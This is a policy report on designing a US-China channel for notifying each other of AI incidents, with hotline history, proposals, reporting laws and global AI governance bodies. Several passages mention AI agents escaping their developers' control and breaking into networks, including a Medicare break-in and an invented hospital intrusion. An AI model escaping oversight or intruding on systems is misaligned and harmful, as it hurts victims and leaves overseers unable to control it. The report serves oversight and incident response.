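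Beijing has usually returned to military talks after a crisis. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restart them, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) resumed in April 2024. That September, the American commander for the Indo-Pacific spoke to the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea. After the May 2026 summit, Xi said the two countries should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels. Freeman and McFarland think that Beijing values negotiations about hotlines as a way to repair relations, and that Americans mistake this for a willingness to use the lines in the next crisis.

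China's hotlines with its neighbours show a similar pattern. At least six connect Chinese and Indian units along their disputed border, so local commanders can call each other immediately about a minor clash. China agreed to a naval line with Vietnam in 2024, when relations were good, and has one with Japan's defence ministry. China did not answer the Philippines' calls in August 2023, during a dispute over a reef. It opened a line to Taiwan in 2015 and suspended it the next year, after Taiwanese voters elected a president less friendly to unification.

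The hotlines on the Indian border and the space hotline are as narrow as the Cold War arrangements that stayed in steady use. A local commander on the Indian border can see what has gone wrong, and either side can send a satellite warning without deciding who is to blame. The Indian hotlines also show that Beijing can let fairly junior officers speak when it wants to. It has had a strong reason to do so on that border, where soldiers have died in fights between patrols.

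### What this predicts for an AI channel

Karson and Koh recommend that civilian agencies run an AI incident channel, because political shocks disrupt military contacts more easily. Past events only partly support this reasoning. China suspended civilian cooperation along with military talks in 2022, and left the cybersecurity working group in 2014. The ministry that Prueher could not reach in 2001 was also civilian.

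China's objection to American patrols would matter less for an AI hotline, which would not help American ships operate near China. But Fortune reports that Chinese leaders already suspect hotlines of letting Americans escape the consequences of a provocation, and that suspicion could extend to an AI hotline. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry and Washington called it an accident, Beijing might see the message as an excuse for spying.

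In a calm period, Chinese officials would probably be quick to accept a technical notice about a runaway agent. An explanation or an offer of help would take longer because the leadership would have to approve it. After the Hainan collision, getting approval took about half a day, even for a protest. If the accident came just after an arms sale to Taiwan or new limits on chips, Beijing might not respond at all. It would be more likely to respond if its leaders feared serious damage to China, as they did in 2020.

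Washington should therefore put the facts in its first message instead of asking for a conversation. A warning about a satellite is useful even if no one replies, but a call on the Defense Telephone Link can't begin until both sides agree on who will speak and when. If a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American network, American officials should also be slow to treat silence as a sign of guilt, because Beijing has refused to talk both after American bombs hit its embassy and after its own balloon caused the trouble.

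## How could an AI incident channel work in practice?

An AI incident channel could work as a relay. A company whose AI system has broken into a foreign network would tell a technical agency in its own government. The agency would check the facts and pass them to a duty officer, who would send a short notice to a named counterpart in the other government. Both countries have agencies that could fill these roles, but neither government has publicly assigned them. The first step is the weakest, because no US federal law requires a company to report such an incident to the federal government.

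### The main proposals

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two designs. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for urgent notices. They wrote after the May summit, when Beijing announced that China and the United States would set up a government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Godek and Elmgren propose a broader AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, whose regular meetings would also settle how to send urgent notices. In 2024, Ruhl proposed an agreement on AI incidents modelled on the US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971.

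| | Karson and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | Ruhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Malfunctions, loss of control, theft or misuse by non-state groups, unintended effects abroad | Definitions, routine exchanges, notification procedures and reviews after incidents | Accidents with AI, possibly also notice of major training runs and new military systems |
| Hosts | State Department with CAISI; Foreign Ministry with the CAC | A coordinating group with subgroups, led by appointed representatives | A new line or the existing hotlines |
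| Messages | Technical facts about an incident | Incident notices, plus regular information on risks and domestic rules | Explanations of accidents, and advance notices |
| Control | Civilian | Civilian and military | Civilian and military |

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system that could help prevent wars. Such a system would matter if a conflict had damaged ordinary networks, but it would not have helped in the break-ins of 2026. The networks were working then, and the people who needed to speak either did not know what had happened or waited to speak.

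Ruhl's proposal would reveal the most. He suggested that governments could notify each other of major training runs, just as a 2023 executive order then required American companies to report theirs to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government may no longer have this information to share. Unlike notice of a missile test, notice of a training run could reveal to a competitor how far ahead a company is, which makes it a poor starting point for a channel.

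The proposals also differ on the role of the armed forces. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies in charge, but a purely civilian channel would be of little use if an armed drone malfunctioned at sea. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for military AI that acts in the physical world, and include both military and civilian cybersecurity officials in their subgroups. That division makes sense as long as each desk forwards messages that the other should handle. An AI agent that escaped from a civilian laboratory into a military network would concern both desks, and each might assume the other had already sent a notice.

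### What should trigger a notice?

Karson and Koh would use the channel for single events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude attacks that a government has clearly ordered and slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

A high reporting threshold keeps minor incidents out of the channel. If one in a hundred of the 306 escapes the CLTR counted in July 2026 had been serious enough to report, duty officers would have handled about three that month. Governments may also be more willing to admit failures if they rarely have to.

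But this threshold would probably have excluded the Medicare break-in, which did little damage and needed no large-scale response. A similar break-in at a Chinese ministry could still alarm Beijing. A better rule would be triggered by either serious harm or an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a government network or critical infrastructure in the other country. Under the second trigger, the caller wouldn't need to know how much damage the agent had done.

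Even a clear threshold is useless if nobody has the information to apply it. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments have to work out what data is available to whom at each stage of an incident. They also want definitions to cover patterns of incidents. An agent that tries the same tactic on 50 hospitals and fails each time may warrant a notice, even though no single attempt would.

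Governments also have to choose which country must send the notice. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent described a channel through which each country would tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) likewise reported a plan for rapid warnings. Making a model's home country responsible for reporting works badly for open-weight models. If an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers and loses control of it, Beijing has no way of knowing. The government of the country where the operator is should send the notice, and so should any other government that finds out first.

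### How fast, and with what information?

A notice should arrive before the victim's government decides who was behind the attack, a decision that could take hours or days. The argument for waiting is that early reports are often wrong. Hugging Face was still correcting its account two weeks after its first announcement, and if a government had to withdraw a statement it had made to a rival, the rival would be less likely to believe the next one.

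Governments can avoid much of this problem by splitting the message, as the nuclear accident convention of 1986 does. A first notice would go out within hours, marked as unconfirmed, and further details would follow. It would need to cover only a few points:

- when the agent acted and which networks it entered
- whether it is still running, and how the victim can block it
- what the sender does not yet know
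- whom to contact, and when the next update will come

Karson and Koh suggest drawing on existing systems for classifying AI incidents, including the Common Reporting Framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A template agreed in both languages would also reduce the risk that a translator makes an uncertain statement sound firm.

It is hard for the sender to decide how much to reveal about the security flaw the agent used, because the details that make the sender's account believable can also help the recipient's hackers attack other networks. The sender can reduce this risk by describing only what happened on the victim's system, and by warning the makers of any widely used software with the flaw before sending the message.

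Karson and Koh would keep arguments about attribution out of the channel so that technical staff can exchange facts without a political quarrel. Applied strictly, this rule would also exclude a statement that nobody ordered the break-in, which is what the victim most wants to hear. The rule should allow that statement in the first notice. If the other government disputes it, diplomats can argue elsewhere while the technical staff keep working.

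### Should the channel be voluntary?

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, because the September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification.

A voluntary channel is quicker to set up and gives opponents less to object to. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against letting the talks move towards enforceable limits on American companies. Karson and Koh add that Beijing has demanded concessions before joining earlier arrangements with Washington, but they hope it will have less reason to do so if both governments think they benefit.

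The drawback of voluntary reporting is that a government can stay silent without breaking a promise. A binding duty to report would give governments more to lose by staying silent, but only if the other side could discover the hidden accident. Until it can, the governments that comply would mostly be those that meant to report anyway.

The two governments could instead keep disclosure voluntary but make the procedure for handling messages binding. Each would promise to staff its desk at all hours, acknowledge every message within an hour and deliver it to named officials. Either side could easily check these promises, since it would notice a missing acknowledgement after an hour. Washington and Moscow made a similar choice in 1963, when they promised to maintain their hotline and deliver messages promptly but did not commit to sending any.

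### Who answers at night, and how does the line stay in use?

Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and 12 in summer, so nine-to-five office hours in the two capitals never overlap. A channel without night staff would delay almost every exchange by hours.

The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks Trump and Xi could follow this model if they avoid its limitations. The American centre has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest an AI version with a deputy from CAISI instead. The State Department already has the duty officers and diplomatic experience, and CAISI staff could tell them whether a report made technical sense.

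Karson and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the line working. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* similarly proposes a working group that would start with easy information sharing and expand from there. Officials could exchange public test results, new domestic rules and monthly summaries of minor incidents. These exchanges would give staff on both sides a reason to speak and some practice with each other's terms.

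Sceptics could object that such messages give intelligence to a rival and show little about how the channel would work in a crisis. The Defense Telephone Link provides some evidence for this, since its Chinese staff took test calls but put off sensitive ones. This suggests that drills should test whether staff can get permission to reply, as well as whether the equipment works. A useful drill would start with an unannounced message about a fictional break-in and measure how long each side took to get a reply approved.

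Leaders could also approve a few replies in advance, such as "received", "we are checking" and "the activity has stopped". A junior officer in Beijing could then answer at 3 a.m. without taking a personal risk. China would concede nothing by sending these replies, but together they would show Washington that its warning had reached someone who could act on it.

### Who can test models, and who can commit a government?

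In both countries, the people who understand frontier models best have little authority, while the officials with authority often lack technical knowledge. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap and expects it to limit the talks even when both leaders want them to succeed.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI; the nuclear weapons laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
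| Regulate AI companies | No single federal agency | The CAC, alongside several ministries |
| Investigate cyberattacks | Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Negotiate abroad | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Lead the AI dialogue | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Vice Premier He |

CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. Its annual budget is $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. CAISI also publishes critical assessments of Chinese models, and Asia Society thinks this could make it an awkward diplomatic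 partner for Beijing.

An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. Security agencies would then test the models' hacking skills against a classified standard. This could help officials judge what a runaway agent can do. But participation is voluntary, and testing before release cannot detect incidents that happen afterward, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

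In China the CAC reports to a party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society therefore expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly. But much of the testing skill is in research institutes, and Delo notes that these have no power to demand a company's best models or inspect its internal logs. Several of the institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Beijing presents abroad as its equivalent of a national AI safety institute. The association does not test models itself.

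The Foreign Ministry would be the natural partner for the State Department, but it lacks the rank to direct the CAC or the security ministries. Karson and Koh consider letting the CAC host the Chinese end instead. Notices would then go directly to people who can contact companies and order repairs. But some in Washington would dislike giving the role to an agency that controls online speech and is also a Communist Party office. The CAC is still the better choice for receiving urgent notices, with a copy going to the Foreign Ministry.

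Bessent and He could approve the procedures once and leave daily work to CAISI, the CAC and the diplomats. The two men should not run the desks themselves. Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies involved. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the stalled Geneva meeting of 2024 and recommends that each delegation to the talks combine senior officials with technical experts.

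### Which companies have to report incidents?

A government can only tell other governments about AI incidents it knows of. Delo reports that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report hacks and other incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

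Several other jurisdictions have rules, and their deadlines range from one hour to 15 days.

| Jurisdiction | What companies must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| China, since November 2025 | Serious cyber incidents on their networks in China | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
| California, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" with frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
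| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Chinese cyber rules cover incidents above a certain size, for example a leak of more than a million people's personal data. A provincial office that learns of a major incident must inform the national CAC within an hour. But the rules apply to the network that suffers the damage, so a Chinese company whose agent broke into a foreign server might have nothing to report.

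Other Chinese rules apply more directly to AI. Karson and Koh report that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so officials are expected to prepare for them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Chinese providers of deepfake services must report illegal content to the CAC in a "timely" way. That rule was written for user-made content, so it would not clearly cover a runaway agent.

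California's law targets frontier AI, but its threshold is high. A theft of model weights or a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare break-in injured nobody and might not have been covered at all. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the federal government but does not have to.

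The European code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, fits the purpose better. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Even two days would be slow for a government deciding whether it is under attack, and the report would go to Brussels.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven design choices. One is whether companies report only actual harm or also events that could have caused it. Including those events would make an incident channel much more useful, because a warning helps most before anyone gets hurt.

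Companies' own promises do not fill the gap. In 2025 Anthropic promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger safeguards, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information about models that posed serious public risks. Both statements concerned a model's capabilities rather than anything it had done. The Future of Life Institute's later edition, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

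Companies have understandable reasons to resist a legal duty to report, since an early report could leak, invite lawsuits or turn out to be a false alarm. Congress could address some of these concerns by keeping first reports confidential and protecting companies that correct them in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already advises developers to prepare response plans and test how staff report problems to managers. Adding a call to CAISI to those plans would take little extra work.

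A company should usually contact the victim directly as well, since that is the quickest way to stop the damage. But a Chinese ministry may not trust an email from an American company, and US officials should not first hear of the incident from Chinese officials. The company can avoid both problems by telling the victim and CAISI at the same time.

### An invented break-in, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent at a San Francisco laboratory breaks into a Chengdu hospital's computers on a Tuesday in December while looking for medical data. The first alarm sounds at 2 p.m. in San Francisco, which is 5 p.m. in Washington and 6 a.m. on Wednesday in China. The table shows how a working channel might handle the incident and what could go wrong today.

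| Hours after alarm | Time in Washington / Beijing | What should happen | Where it could fail today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 p.m. / 6 a.m. | A monitor shows the agent contacting an outside server | Staff may dismiss the alarm, as some at OpenAI did in June |
| 1 | 6 p.m. / 7 a.m. | The laboratory stops the agent and saves its logs | Other copies may still be running |
| 2 | 7 p.m. / 8 a.m. | The hospital finds its patient records frozen | Its staff can see an intruder but not a motive |
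| 3 | 8 p.m. / 9 a.m. | The laboratory identifies the hospital and calls CAISI | No federal law requires the call, and lawyers may want to wait |
| 5 | 10 p.m. / 11 a.m. | CAISI checks the facts and alerts the State Department | The two agencies have no published procedure for this |
| 6 | 11 p.m. / noon | The State Department sends a first notice to the CAC | The governments have named no contact and agreed no format |
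| 7 | midnight / 1 p.m. | The CAC acknowledges it and finds the hospital's report | The duty officer may need permission to reply |
| 8 | 1 a.m. / 2 p.m. | The hospital closes the agent's way in | The notice may still be with diplomats |
| 18 | 11 a.m. / midnight | Beijing sends an official response | It may stay silent if relations are bad |

The American notice would reach Beijing just in time. If the hospital took the full four hours that Chinese rules allow most organisations, its report with the evidence of an attack would arrive at the provincial CAC office at noon and could reach the national office by 1 p.m., at almost the same time as the American explanation.

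If the laboratory's lawyers waited until 9 a.m. on Wednesday in San Francisco to call anyone, it would be 1 a.m. on Thursday in Beijing, and Chinese officials would have spent 12 hours with an unexplained break-in at a hospital. By then, security officials could have told the leadership that it looked like an American operation, and anyone who explained the incident later would have to persuade leaders who had already made up their minds.

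A simple calculation shows why the laboratory's call matters so much. The warning has to pass through five handovers: from the laboratory to CAISI, then to the State Department, the Chinese duty desk, the CAC's technical staff and the hospital. Suppose the first happens in time in only 20% of cases and each of the others in 80%, and that failures are independent. These figures are invented. The chance that the warning arrives in time is:

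0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 8%

Making the other four handovers perfect would raise this only to 20%. Raising just the first to 80% would raise it to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With these figures, a federal reporting law that companies obeyed would do more than a flawless line to Beijing. Doing both would be better, and Karson and Koh argue that governments should not wait for mature domestic reporting before they set up the channel. Washington can start on both now, and a drill with Beijing would show Congress where the missing information should have come from.

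If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, the delay would probably come at a different point, when Beijing had to decide whether to admit the accident to Washington. The CAC could order the company to hand over its logs, so Beijing might have the facts within hours, but an official who sent the notice without approval would be taking a risk. In that case, advance permission to send a basic first notice would help more than another reporting rule for Chinese companies.

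## Which international AI bodies is China in, and which leave it out?

China takes part in all the main United Nations forums on AI and signed the closing statements of three of the four global AI summits. It does not belong to the groups in which the United States and its allies test frontier models together and collect safety reports from companies. In 2026 China founded its own AI organisation, which the United States has not joined. No AI body that includes both countries can inspect a laboratory, require a government to report an incident or order a company to stop.

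| Body | United States | China | What it does | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yes | Yes | Lets all governments discuss AI | First session, July 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Individual experts | Individual experts | Summarises the evidence | First report, July 2026 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Can draft treaty rules if no state objects | Review conference due in November 2026 |
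| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | Yes | Yes | Issues non-binding statements | Shenzhen summit, November 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes | No | Tests models jointly | New name, December 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Yes | No | Collects companies' safety reports | Revised reporting framework, May 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | No | Yes | Plans training, technology sharing and common standards | First ratifications, November 2026 |

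### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

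| Summit | Main statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul statement was the most specific of the four. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for example when it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight. It is unclear why China did not join. One Chinese company, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), went further than its government and joined 15 other developers in promising to publish safety plans and to say which risks they would not accept.

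At the Paris summit, the focus shifted from catastrophic risk towards access, jobs and energy use. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi statement, which is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI. The two countries have therefore both signed the statements from two summits, neither of which set limits or required them to report anything.

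Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, including China, have nominated experts to advise on it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. China remained in this Western-led project for the second edition, which the United States reportedly declined to back.

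### Groups of allies that leave China out

The national institutes that test AI models formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have run joint tests to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same model. At the end of 2025, they renamed the network to stress measurement instead of safety.

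China had no national institute when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began, but that can't fully explain its absence, because Kenya joined without one. Joint testing takes trust, and the founders mostly chose countries that already shared sensitive information. As a result, the officials who know most about testing frontier models meet regularly without their Chinese counterparts.

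China is also outside the G7, the group of seven large advanced democracies. In 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects companies' reports on how they follow the code. China isn't an OECD member, but in 2019 it endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's at a summit of the G20, a wider group of large economies.

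The Hiroshima process seems to have lost some political support. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that officials updated the reporting framework in May, but G7 leaders left it out of their texts at Évian, France, in June. The leaders did discuss sharing information about AI incidents. France included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea and the heads of AI companies in the discussions, but not China. The seven governments could therefore agree on a way to report incidents to each other that China had no part in designing.

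China took no part in drafting the first binding international treaty on AI and has not signed it. The treaty was written by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, and requires parties to use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is based on a union of countries that respect those values, though the Council also wants to work with other states (Council of Europe, 2024). The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. Even if China signed, the treaty would be of little use for AI accidents between rivals, because it deals mainly with how each government protects people on its own territory and lets parties exclude national security.

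The US State Department launched a newer group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. It aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI equipment among partners, not to address AI safety. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### The United Nations track

The United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and each co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted in March, called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI that helps countries develop. It excludes military AI. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, called for wealthier countries to support capacity building in poorer ones, which means helping them build up the skills, computers and data that AI needs. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

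In August 2025, governments used General Assembly resolution 79/325 to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two bodies that look permanent but are quite weak. The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a UN press release on EIN Presswire. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

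The United States voted against appointing the panel in February 2026, although its members include American experts. Song Haitao, one of its Chinese members, heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. In Geneva in July, he told governments that developing countries lack the means to assess models, audit their security and set standards, and that open-source AI can be adapted to local needs. Xinhua's Chinese-language service reports that he also praised China's work on capacity building at the UN. Members may comment on their own governments, but such praise makes the panel's independence harder to defend to sceptics in Washington.

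In its first report, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (cited by Tanner and colleagues). The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs feared that doing so would politicise the evidence.

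The first Global Dialogue, open to all 193 UN members, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for a focus on capacity building and for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. That sounds like a complaint about American efforts to keep Chinese technology out of other countries' networks.

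China's emphasis on capacity building is popular with other governments. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first. A forum in which each government has an equal voice will therefore tend to spend more time on access to AI than on runaway agents, whatever China does.

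The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel's members serve for three years. People at a Brookings meeting in July were divided about the Geneva session. Several were mildly encouraged, partly because the panel had extended the UN's attention beyond capacity building to safety and security, but others found the discussion too abstract. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceded at a summit the same week that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

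That summit, AI for Good, is an annual event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. It also hosted the first meeting of a new commission of heads of state, UN officials and company executives. The commission includes Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft from the United States and the telecoms company ZTE from China. It is meant to expand access to technology rather than regulate it, and has no members from civil society or universities.

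At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. If American testers accepted, they could compare methods with their Chinese counterparts without China having to join the network of institutes. But both sides would probably not share their best tests of dangerous skills.

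### What China has proposed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China used it to call for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test AI systems and classify them by risk. China also said that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and "technological monopolies", plainly referring to American alliances and export controls. It supported talks within the UN on a new international institution.

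The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese government published in July 2025, is more practical. Its 13 points cover subjects such as data, energy use, open-source software and standards. On safety, it calls on countries to assess risks, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. This is close to an incident channel, but China didn't say who would share what or how soon. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day the plan was released.

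Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

The only full list of WAICO's first signatories to surface comes from a lifestyle site, Supercar Blondie, in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. The list includes Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia, but no G7 country. Eight more governments signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, which carries a Chinese government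 text. By November the total was 38. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and joined Pax Silica three weeks apart, so membership does not mean siding with Beijing on everything.

Published descriptions of WAICO's purpose differ in how much they say about safety. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, from Kenya's public broadcaster, reports that under the founding agreement WAICO should make AI beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three main functions:

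- harmonising technical standards
- making different countries' AI systems work together
- supporting open-source development

In July, Xinhua's Chinese-language service set out three priorities: capacity building, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. None concerns dangerous models or incidents. Xinhua also assured potential members that joining would place no unnecessary limits on their AI development.

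WAICO's assurance that it will not constrain its members matters more than the word "safe" in its agreement. WAICO could still help them, for example by training officials to test models, and a country that can test models is less likely to deploy a dangerous one by mistake. But there is no sign that WAICO will be able to investigate a Chinese company's accident. The United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, is also not a member, so WAICO's rules would not reach most frontier development.

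China is moving quickly to set up WAICO. Its legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the state broadcaster's Vesti (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

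It is uncertain whether WAICO legally existed by early December. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), on the Russian accounting site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it. The date more likely applies only to the decree, because treaties that create organisations usually take effect only after several countries ratify them, and only China and Russia are publicly known to have done so.

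Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance, while Beijing presents it as support for the UN. After the Shanghai conference, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, briefed more than 70 countries and organisations on WAICO in New York, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Chinese state media. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He did not say the UN would work through it, and Xinhua describes cooperation with the UN as something WAICO has yet to explore. The two descriptions of WAICO are compatible for now, but they would conflict if it adopted standards that competed with those of UN agencies.

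China also promotes its ideas in groups that have no American member. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group in Eurasia, adopted a declaration on AI cooperation. *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reprints the text. The declaration names nine countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Pakistan, but not India, which is also a member of the organization.

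### Military AI

Three separate processes deal with the military use of AI. China has engaged with each of them, but it has endorsed little.

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action there, which mainly urged governments to keep talking. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

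The Seoul blueprint said governments should keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, which would cover an AI system that warns of an incoming attack. China declined that text, but two months later in Lima it accepted a narrower statement with the United States that covered only the decision itself. Its refusal in Seoul therefore did not mean that it rejected human control of nuclear weapons. It may have objected to the wider wording, the forum, or other parts of the blueprint.

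The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing countries promise, among other things, to review new weapons for compliance with international law, to train the people who use them, and to make it possible to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Being able to switch systems off would be valuable between rivals whose drones operate close together. However, nobody checks whether governments keep these promises.

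Countries have held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons. China and the United States are both parties. Members can add binding rules, as they did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people. But any member can block an agreement, and members have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. The expert group running the talks had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to finish its work.

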